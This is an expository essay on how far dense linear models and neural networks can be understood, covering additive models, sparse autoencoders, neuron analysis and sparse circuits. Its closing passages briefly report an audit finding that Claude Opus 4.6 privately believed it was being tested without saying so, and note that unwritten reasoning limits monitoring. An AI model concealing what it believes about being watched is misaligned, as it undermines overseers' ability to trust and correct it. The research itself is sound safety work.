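The researchers connect this with the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Most people who are told about a politically active woman named Linda think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description more convincing but less probable. Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because an added condition can make a rule more accurate for the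 cases it still covers. But it can also make the rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* found a clearer preference for longer explanations. In its first experiment, 216 people chose between three-factor and six-factor explanations of why a fictional customer had seen an advertisement or failed to get a loan. They preferred six factors in both settings. In a second experiment, about loan decisions, 960 people again preferred six factors, except when the customer had been refused a small loan for a laptop, where the difference wasn't significant. The researchers expect the preference to reverse at some point for lists longer than those they tested.

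These experiments measured whether people like an explanation or find it plausible, not whether they understand the model. Understanding a model requires being able to do something with it, such as predicting its output. In the experiments with New York apartments, people predicted a model's output much worse when they saw eight coefficients than when they saw two. So someone could prefer six factors to three but understand the model less well with six.

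Plausibility can also mislead experts. Suppose a sparse model of lung disease leaves out smoking because a breathing test already carries the same information. A doctor may reject it in favor of a longer model that predicts equally well but looks more sensible because it includes smoking. The longer model's coefficient for smoking is small, and it leaves out the harm that already shows up in the breathing test. A doctor who took that coefficient for the whole effect would conclude that smoking hardly matters.

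## Can a dense model be understood in parts?

An analyst can keep all the variables and divide the model into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Linear models suit this because each prediction is a sum, and grouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total.

### One prediction at a time

For a single prediction, the smallest part is the contribution of one variable:

contribution = coefficient × (value − average value)

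In the first rent formula, the flat of 50 square metres had contributions of −120, 40 and −20 euros, which put its rent 100 euros below average. SHAP, a popular method for explaining complex models, also gives each variable a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent variables, SHAP's numbers are exactly the contributions above.

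Subtracting a variable's average from its value makes its contribution independent of where the scale has its zero. Suppose a model adds 2 units per degree Celsius. On a 20-degree day, the coefficient times the temperature is 40, but it is about 76 if we convert the model to Fahrenheit. If the average temperature is 15 degrees Celsius and we subtract it first, the contribution is 10 on both scales.

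Comparisons other than with the average can also be sensible. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how they differ from people who got a loan, and measuring against those people's averages can change every contribution.

### Subtotals for groups

Suppose an analyst sorts the 60 variables in a larger model of rents into six groups. The table shows how the groups affect the prediction for one flat, in euros.

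| Group | Variables | Increases | Decreases | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and layout | 12 | 30 | −150 | −120 |
| Transport | 10 | 95 | −25 | 70 |
| Building | 9 | 20 | −45 | −25 |
| Fittings | 11 | 60 | −15 | 45 |
| Energy | 8 | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | 210 | −205 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 425 | −470 | −45 |

If the average rent is 800 euros, the prediction is 755. A reader can see from six subtotals that the predicted rent is below average mainly because of the flat's size and layout, and that good transport offsets more than half of that reduction.

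The neighbourhood has the smallest subtotal, 5 euros, but its variables push the prediction up and down more than those of any other group. Low crime adds 120 euros and a nearby park adds 90, while traffic noise subtracts 130 and poor schools subtract 75. If the city bans lorries from the street and the noise falls to the average level, the predicted rent rises to 885 euros, which a reader could not work out from the subtotal alone.

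Listing increases and decreases separately, as in the table, makes such cancellation visible. Checking how much each subtotal varies across all flats also helps, because a group whose terms cancel out for one flat may dominate the prediction for another.

When variables are strongly correlated, however, their subtotal can be more informative than its parts. The two models that used only floor area and number of rooms had very different coefficients but similar subtotals for most flats. Floor area and number of rooms usually change together, so a reader loses little by treating them as "size". Merging noise and schools loses more information, because they can easily change independently.

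In the superconductor data, a physicist could start with eight subtotals, one for each property of the elements, instead of 80 coefficients.

Groups can also contain smaller groups. If 1,000 variables are split into ten groups, each with ten subgroups of ten variables, a reader can look at the ten group subtotals, choose the most interesting group, and do the same with its subgroups and then with the variables in one subgroup. The reader reaches a single variable after looking at 30 numbers instead of 1,000. But someone has to find groupings that make sense at every level, and interactions between groups would make the subtotals depend on each other.

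### Principal components

If nobody knows how to group the variables, an analyst can use their correlations to derive new variables. Principal component analysis replaces the variables with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For floor area and number of rooms, the components are the sum and the difference, and the sum accounts for 97.5% of the variance.

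A dataset normally has as many principal components as variables, but if the variables are strongly correlated, the first few components may contain nearly all the variance. A model that uses only those has few coefficients. Because the components are uncorrelated, adding or removing one doesn't change the least-squares coefficients of the others.

A component that varies little can still help predict the outcome. In the first set of flats, the sum of floor area and rooms explains 31% of the variation in rent on its own, compared with 41% for the sum and difference together. The difference has only 2.5% of the predictors' variance, yet it adds about a quarter of the variation the model explains. In the second set, dropping the difference lowers the share explained only from 36.1% to 35.7%.

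A bigger problem for readers is that components often have no name. A component that combines floor area and rooms can be called "size", but with 60 variables, a component is usually a mixture of all 60, such as 0.21 × floor area − 0.14 × traffic noise + 0.09 × age of the boiler, and so on. A model with ten components has only ten coefficients, but the reader needs 600 weights to know what the components are. Later components tend to be the hardest to name, because the method forces them to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones whether or not they correspond to anything real.

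In Lipton's terms, such a model is easy to simulate once somebody has computed the components, but it isn't decomposable. It's also still dense in the original variables. For example, the model that uses only the sum expands to 0.28 × floor area + 0.28 × rooms.

### A curve for each variable

A generalised additive model also has a separate part for each variable, but the part can be a curve instead of a straight line:

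prediction = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose rents are high in new buildings, low in 1960s buildings, and high again in buildings from before 1914. A straight line through these data may be nearly flat, so a reader would conclude that a building's age hardly matters. A U-shaped curve has the same number of variables and describes the pattern correctly.

Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s. The original way to fit them, backfitting, starts with a rough guess for every curve. It then picks one variable, subtracts the other curves' contributions from the outcome, and fits a smooth curve to what is left. It cycles through the variables this way until the curves stop changing.

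Räz points out that the effect of changing one variable still doesn't depend on the others, so people can plot and study each curve separately. But they can no longer infer a whole curve from the effect at one point. For example, people who know how an extra year affects the rent of a new building can't infer how it affects the rent of an old one.

In 2012, Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke compared ways of fitting the curves. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) reports that they got substantially more accurate models by building each curve from many small decision trees. In 2013, they and Giles Hooker added functions of selected pairs of variables, which a reader can view as coloured maps. According to Zhang, Martinelli and John's *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025), the method first fits all the single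 curves, then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error. With 60 variables there are 1,770 possible pairs, so a model with ten selected pairs has 70 parts to look at instead of 1,830.

The explainable boosting machine, part of the software in *InterpretML* (2019), builds on this work. It trains on one variable at a time, cycling through them in very small steps so that their order doesn't matter.

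*Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* calls a model functionally transparent if it is a sum of functions of one or two variables. This definition is useful for describing a model's form, but it doesn't limit the number of functions, so a model of 1,000 variables with a curve for each variable and a function for each of the 499,500 pairs would qualify.

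### The asthma finding

The best-known success of additive models is in medicine, where Caruana and colleagues used one in 2015 to predict which pneumonia patients would die. As Lengerich and colleagues recount, the model unexpectedly linked asthma to a lower risk of death. This was because doctors had treated patients with asthma as urgent cases, often in intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have turned away patients who needed treatment most.

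Because asthma had its own term, the researchers could see the problem, and a developer could correct that term without changing the others. Deleting the variable and retraining the model would be less safe, since the same error could reappear in the term for a related variable, such as inhaler use.

This is a good argument for additive models, but a weaker one for curves. Asthma is a yes-or-no variable, so its term is a single number, which an ordinary linear model would have shown just as clearly. The discovery also depended on readers knowing what effect to expect from asthma, and few people have any such expectation about a variable like the weighted entropy of the thermal conductivity.

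### Separate and joint effects

As with products of variables, a model that includes pairs can store the same effect in a variable's curve or in a pair's table. The functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity by dividing the model into a constant, a function for each variable, a function for each pair, and so on. Each variable's function must average zero across the data. Every row and column of a pair's table must also average zero, weighted by how common each combination is. Only one division meets these conditions, except in degenerate cases such as two variables that always coincide.

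Lengerich and colleagues developed an algorithm, which they call purification, to find this division for models built from decision trees. Suppose a model of rents has no separate effects for age and location, only this table for the pair, in euros:

| | Near the station | Far from the station |
|---|---|---|
| Old building | 100 | −60 |
| New building | 40 | −40 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the row for old buildings averages 20. The algorithm subtracts 20 from both entries in that row and adds it to the separate effect of an old building. The row for new buildings averages zero, so it stays the same. The columns now average 60 and −60, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the separate effects of location. The remaining table contains only 20 and −20. Finally, the separate effects of age, 20 and 0, average 10, which the algorithm moves to the constant.

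| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| Constant | 10 |
| Age | old 10, new −10 |
| Location | near 60, far −60 |
| Joint effect | 20 for old and near or new and far, otherwise −20 |

Purification leaves every prediction unchanged. The pair's joint effect had seemed to account for all the variation, but after purification it accounts for only 10%, and location accounts for 88%. If some combinations are more common than others, moving the column averages can change the row averages again, so the algorithm repeats both steps. In the researchers' tests, it moved nearly everything in the first few rounds.

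As with centring, the answer depends on which cases are in the data. If half the flats of each age are near the station, the separate effect of age makes old buildings 20 euros more expensive than new ones, but if only 20% are near it, the effect makes them 4 euros cheaper.

Purification visibly changed models of real data. In a model of Californian house prices, it corrected a map of latitude and longitude that had put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Models that fit single curves before pairs needed less correction than models that fit both together. Even so, in a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed considerably. Purified curves can also be more jagged, because they contain irregularities that the maps had hidden.

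Purification doesn't solve the problem of correlated variables. Zhang and colleagues discuss concurvity, where a curve of one variable closely matches a sum of curves of others. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended directly on three variables, one of which was almost exactly the square of a fourth. A model with the right three had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing the near-square with the fourth variable raised the error only to 0.539, although the new model implied a different cause. More flexible curves make such substitutions easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour showing experts several good models instead of one.

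### How hard are curves to read?

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that 144 plots of curves required, on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor of a plot's average rating was its number of kinks, meaning points where the curve turns from rising to falling or back. The researchers fitted this formula, which explains 86.4% of the variation in the ratings:

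effort = 1.72 + 1.38 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

A curve without kinks scores 1.7, one with six kinks scores 4.4, and one with 50 scores 7.1. The first kink adds about one point, but the twelfth adds only about 0.1, so smoothing a slightly wavy curve lowers the score more than removing a few kinks from a very jagged one.

The researchers recruited 83 people and excluded 26 who failed to answer all five questions in a test on line graphs, so the remaining participants were better than average at reading graphs. They saw curves without context, and the researchers left measuring the effort of interpreting several variables at once to later work. We can't calculate that effort by adding up the ratings for single curves, because the reader also has to compare the curves.

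A model with 60 curves is probably harder to understand than one with 60 coefficients, because no single number can summarize a curve with several bends. *NIMO* (Xu, Negri and Roth, 2025) makes this criticism of additive models. Its method keeps one coefficient per variable, which describes that variable's effect when all the others are average, and uses a neural network to adjust the coefficient for each case. This restores a short global summary, but the reader also has to understand the adjustments. *BAM* (2026) restricts the functions for pairs of variables to compact formulas, arguing that free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own.

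People may struggle to understand even models without curved terms. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues found in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that skilled participants couldn't reliably reproduce the behaviour of small logistic models from their coefficients. They consider additive extensions of these models even harder to understand.

### One coefficient at a time

People usually explain a linear model one variable at a time, and the order can matter a lot. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) describes such an explanation as a coordinate path, which starts with every coefficient at zero and changes one coefficient per step until it reaches the finished model.

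Their example predicts a child's age from standardised height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The minus sign is puzzling at first, because heavier children are generally older. The table shows the average squared error after each step of three paths to this model. With both coefficients at zero, the error is 2.04.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
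|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | |
| Weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | |
| Height at 1.70, then weight, then height at 2.12 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Starting with weight more than doubles the error, because the model then predicts that heavier children are younger. Starting with height is much easier to follow. The listener first learns that taller children are older, and then that heavier children tend to be younger than others of the same height.

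The shortest path to any model has one step for each nonzero coefficient. These coefficients all start at zero, so each needs at least one step, and one step is enough to set it to its final value. Counting steps is therefore the same as measuring sparsity. But the first two paths in the table have the same number of steps, even though one is clearly worse. For this reason, the companion paper, *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), calls the step count an incomplete measure.

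Bertsimas and colleagues instead add up the errors along the path, multiplying the error after the first step by γ, after the second by γ², and so on. Lower scores are better. If γ is 1, the three-step path scores 1.28 and the shorter path, which begins with the full coefficient for height, scores 1.38. If γ is 2, later steps count more, and the shorter path scores better, with 3.26 against 4.92. An analyst can choose a larger γ to favor short explanations or a smaller γ to favor ones that are roughly right from the start.

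The score depends only on the errors, so a first step about height and a first step about some obscure laboratory value score the same if they reduce the error equally. If a dense model's variables are independent and matter equally, every order is equally good, so choosing an order doesn't make the model easier to understand.

### Summaries by language models

Language models can turn a long list of contributions or curves into prose. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models could describe, interpret and debug additive models. The same year, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, who worked on a tool that puts SHAP values into words, gave MIT News a reason for preferring prose to charts. If a chart shows only the top ten variables, he said, people might wonder what happened to the others.

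In practice, written summaries often leave out even more. In He and Martens (2026), *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, each summary covered four variables, although the datasets had between 8 and 40. The researchers started with the worst of four batches, which contained 100 summaries by an older DeepSeek model. About 30 had a mistake in a variable's rank, sign or value. In one, weekend drinking appeared to improve a student's chance of passing an exam when it lowered it. After a program compared the summaries with the original numbers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised them twice, only three still had mistakes.

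*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the possibility that language models reverse the signs of contributions that seem counterintuitive, and do so more for some social groups than for others. This is a particular worry with dense models, because they can have many counterintuitive signs when their variables are correlated. A writer who reversed the sign of the asthma term would have removed the most important warning in the pneumonia model.

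Fluent summaries can also give readers false confidence. In *NEURON* (2026), summaries for doctors mentioned variables that accounted for 94% of the total size of the contributions, and scored 0.81 on a set of human-oriented criteria, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that highly rated summaries of electricity forecasts didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When the forecasting model received abnormal inputs, the summaries made it harder to recognise that its forecasts were unreliable.

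That experiment used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers, so its results may not apply to people. One of the tasks was also a poor test of understanding. The models had to classify the size of a forecast's error into one of four categories, and their accuracy was 42% with the numbers alone and 39% with a summary added, both below the 48% they would have scored by always answering "medium".

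Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested a much stronger language model, GPT-6 Astra, on 32 models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 variables. The 32 models included logistic regressions, additive models and neural networks. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. From these it wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's standard formula.

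The researchers had hidden a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor with its direction reversed. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, without any hint that there was one. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 15% of the reports that the researchers could check described something that wasn't in the model. Most of the other reports that failed the check described something real but very small. Even an accurate description of a model includes the noise that the model has learned, and only 11% of the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed in the unaltered models held in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables.

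These formulas were faithful but long. The median formula had 128 terms, about three times as many as the analyst's and five for every variable. A computer can use such a formula to check a written summary, but a doctor would find it no easier to read than a dense model.

Even a good writer can summarize only some dense models both briefly and faithfully. If six named subtotals account for nearly all the differences between predictions and don't interact, a reader who knows them understands most of what the model does, even if it has hundreds of variables. The reader still has to look at the variables within a subtotal to answer questions about a single one. If 1,000 unrelated variables matter about equally, a writer can say so briefly, but can't briefly explain why one person's prediction is higher than another's.

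## How do dense linear models compare with neural networks?

A dense linear model has a reputation for being easier to understand than a neural network, even when nobody can summarise it. A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums, applies a simple non-linear function to them, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Without those functions, the whole network would reduce to one linear model.

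Lipton argued that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, because the comparison depends on the sense of transparency. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, since nobody can guarantee in advance that training a network will work on a new problem. But they can lose simulatability, meaning that a person can work through the whole model, when they have very many variables. They can also lose decomposability, meaning that each part has an intuitive explanation, when their variables are heavily engineered.

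A neural network can often use raw inputs. In a hospital, it might take a patient's hourly heart rate directly, while a linear model might need someone to construct a variable such as the steepest fall in any six hours. Lipton cites his own earlier work on clinical records, where linear models approached a network's performance only by losing decomposability. So we often have to choose between a linear model, whose training we understand, and a network, whose inputs we understand.

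This advantage of networks is limited to their inputs. A doctor knows what a heart rate at 3 a.m. is, but not what happens to it in the network's thousands of sums, and decomposability requires those sums to have a meaning too. Lipton also acknowledges that linear models seem to have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason for it.

### What linearity is good for

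Suppose a lender's linear model has 500 named variables and rejects anyone who scores below 600. An applicant scores 580, and the coefficient for income is 4 points per 1,000 euros. The lender can divide the 20-point shortfall by 4 to find that the applicant would have needed 5,000 euros more income. If several variables change at once, their effects on the score add up.

In a neural network, the effect of another 1,000 euros of income depends on the applicant's other values, and the next 1,000 may have a different effect. A computer can still rerun the network with a higher income, but it has to search through combinations when many variables could change together. Lipton similarly notes that changing one pixel can produce a very different saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output.

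Linearity also helps an auditor who is looking for bias. The gap between two groups' average scores is exactly the sum of each coefficient times the gap in that variable's average. Suppose women and men differ on only three of the 500 variables:

| Variable | Coefficient | Women's average minus men's | Effect on the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| Career breaks (years) | −5 | 1.2 | −6 |
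| Late payments | −10 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Total | | | −9 |

An auditor can also measure the total gap for a network by averaging its predictions, but needs a convention to divide that gap among the variables. For the linear model, the division is exact however dense the model is, and a computer can sort the terms by size. The auditor does need named variables, which the final layer of an image classifier doesn't have.

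In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people were better at predicting how small linear models behave on new inputs than how small networks do, but with 500 variables everybody would use a computer for either. The linear model still has an advantage, because a computer can immediately find the highest score it can ever produce by giving every variable its most favourable value. A developer can then rule out any higher score. Finding the highest score of a large network is a hard search, so a developer who has tested a million inputs may still get an unexpectedly high score from the next one.

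A model can be predictable and still be wrong. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines when a linear model is also more accurate than a network in a new setting. Suppose a network trained at one hospital learns a curve that puts some patients' risk 4 points above the best straight line. If their correct risk at a second hospital is only 1 point above the line, the network is wrong by 3 points and the linear model by 1. If it is 3 points above, the network is wrong by 1 point and the linear model by 3. In the simplest case the paper analyses, the linear model is more accurate when less than half of the curve carries over. But linear relationships can also fail to carry over, and using a linear model does not prevent the resulting errors.

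### Dense linear maps inside a network

Neural networks contain dense linear models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of 3,072 numbers, called activations. A linear map from one such list to another of the same length has about 9.4 million coefficients, and each of its outputs is a dense linear model with 3,072 inputs. Anyone can look up the coefficients of a model with public weights, but the variables they multiply have no names.

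It is hard to name these variables one at a time, because a network can store more concepts than it has units. Here two units keep track of three topics:

| Topic of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit stands for a topic. Unit 2 rises for law and falls for football, and unit 1 falls for both. But the sum −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2 equals about 1 for law and −0.5 for the other two topics. The network can therefore recover each topic from a combination of units, as long as topics rarely occur together. Researchers call this superposition.

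A combination of thousands of units is much harder to recognise. Suppose half of all texts are about law, and these texts shift each of 4,000 independent units up or down by a twentieth of its standard deviation. A linear model that used one unit to judge whether a text was about law would be right 51% of the time. With ten units it would be right 53% of the time, and with all 4,000 it would be right 94% of the time. No small group of units holds enough of the information to be labelled "law".

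A probe is a linear model that reads a concept from a network's activations. Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so they have to know in advance which concept they are looking for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second model used to look for concepts without labeled examples. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the few that are active. It is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping few features active.

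For the two units above, a good autoencoder would compute a score for each topic and replace negative scores with zero. A text about law then gets scores of 0, 1, 0, and multiplying the 1 by the pattern for law gives back the original activations. A text about both law and football has activations of −1 and 0. Its scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, which identify the right topics but rebuild the activations as −0.5 and 0, half their original size.

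*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features are better than raw activations for detecting concepts. The tests covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and mainly used the language model Gemma-2-9B. The standard methods included dense linear probes on the raw activations. The sparse probes used the lasso on at most 128 features, from autoencoders that had between about 16,000 and a million features. The researchers expected sparse probes to help most when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

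Sparse probes didn't help in any of these conditions. Even with plenty of good data, they beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. A version that used the whole text instead of the last token did better on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7% when the standard methods also used the whole text.

A feature can be too narrow to carry over to another language. One feature detected mentions of living rooms almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

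This experiment measured the probes' accuracy, not how well people understood them. A probe with 16 named features may be worth some loss of accuracy, just as a score card can be. But the names have to be right, and another language model usually writes them. One feature with an AUC of 0.989 for detecting Italian subjects was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A plausible label is also weak evidence that a network uses a concept. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders, probes and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing because their coefficients are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

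Sparse features did have one success in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. A feature for ungrammatical text helped reveal that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled. The dense probe also flagged such sentences, but the feature classified them more accurately.

Kantamneni later worked on a different remedy, which translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe a list of activations and another to rebuild the list from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than faithful description, the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

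### Are single neurons readable after all?

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that the problem was never as bad as it seemed. They looked at neurons, which are units inside each layer. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the list of activations, and its own activation determines how much of that pattern it adds.

In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now attributes the low figure to poor tools and older network designs. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

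*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps produce the word "John" in answers about both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's inputs have nothing in common but its output is the same, so whether it counts as having one meaning depends on whether meaning is defined by inputs or outputs. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

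If these results hold, networks are more decomposable than most researchers thought, but that doesn't make them simulatable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

Only some of a network's neurons may matter for any one input. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse. According to a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the paper found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. But in a network with a million neurons, the remaining 8% would still be 80,000 neurons.

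Readable neurons also aren't necessarily the best detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to find harmful text without any further training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Networks with few connections

A neural network can be made sparse during training, as a linear model can with the lasso. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained at OpenAI to write Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest coefficients in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about one coefficient in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

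They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed units by fixing them at their average values, and it removed as many as it could without making the model fail. The remaining units and connections form a circuit. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

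A person can follow the whole circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

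The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list lies inside another list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism.

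Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero coefficients improves both, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero coefficients. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

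The three circuits that the researchers explained in detail were among the easiest, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task.

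A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined coefficients one by one and found explanations for a substantial share of the non-zero ones in sparse models, but not in dense models. Sparsity again makes the models more decomposable but not simulatable.

Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps to translate between the two. They changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

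### A different linear model for every input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrote a dense network's whole calculation for one input as a linear map. The method relies on the fact that many non-linear steps multiply a number by something that depends on the input. One such function, Swish, multiplies x by a value between 0 and 1 that rises with x. When x is 2, the multiplier is 0.88. If we freeze it there, the function becomes linear:

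| x | Real multiplier | Real output | Output with the multiplier frozen at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

Golden froze the corresponding values throughout several language models, the largest of which had 70 billion coefficients. For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", the resulting linear maps reproduced the models' outputs with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision.

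This gives exact contributions, but the linear model has about 75 million coefficients. Llama 3.2 3B splits that phrase into eight tokens, counting a marker at the start, and each token needs its own map with 9.4 million coefficients. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each map's effect. The strongest correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most", and "most" is the word the model predicts next. In the early layers, the directions don't correspond to anything intelligible.

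The coefficients are also valid only for that exact input. In the Swish example, raising x slightly from 2 increases the output by about 1.09 per unit, not 0.88, because the multiplier rises too. We therefore can't use Golden's map to predict the effect of even a small change in the input, whereas the lender could read the effect of a change in income from its coefficient.

Other researchers use linear maps that are approximate but reusable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens, which averages a network's local slopes over many positions in many texts to get one linear map per layer. Researchers use it to read which concepts a model represents partway through a calculation. Some positions add enough noise to spoil the average, so a newer version mostly discards them.

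### The retreat from full explanation

Gao and colleagues say that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Non-linearity doesn't have to be the reason, since some dense linear models can't be described simply either.

The largest efforts to explain neural networks completely have changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long tried to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact, but a complete account proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

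Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what a model writes. Building tools that translate internal activity into text has proved easier than producing a full explanation, and Anthropic uses these tools in some of its monitoring of deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
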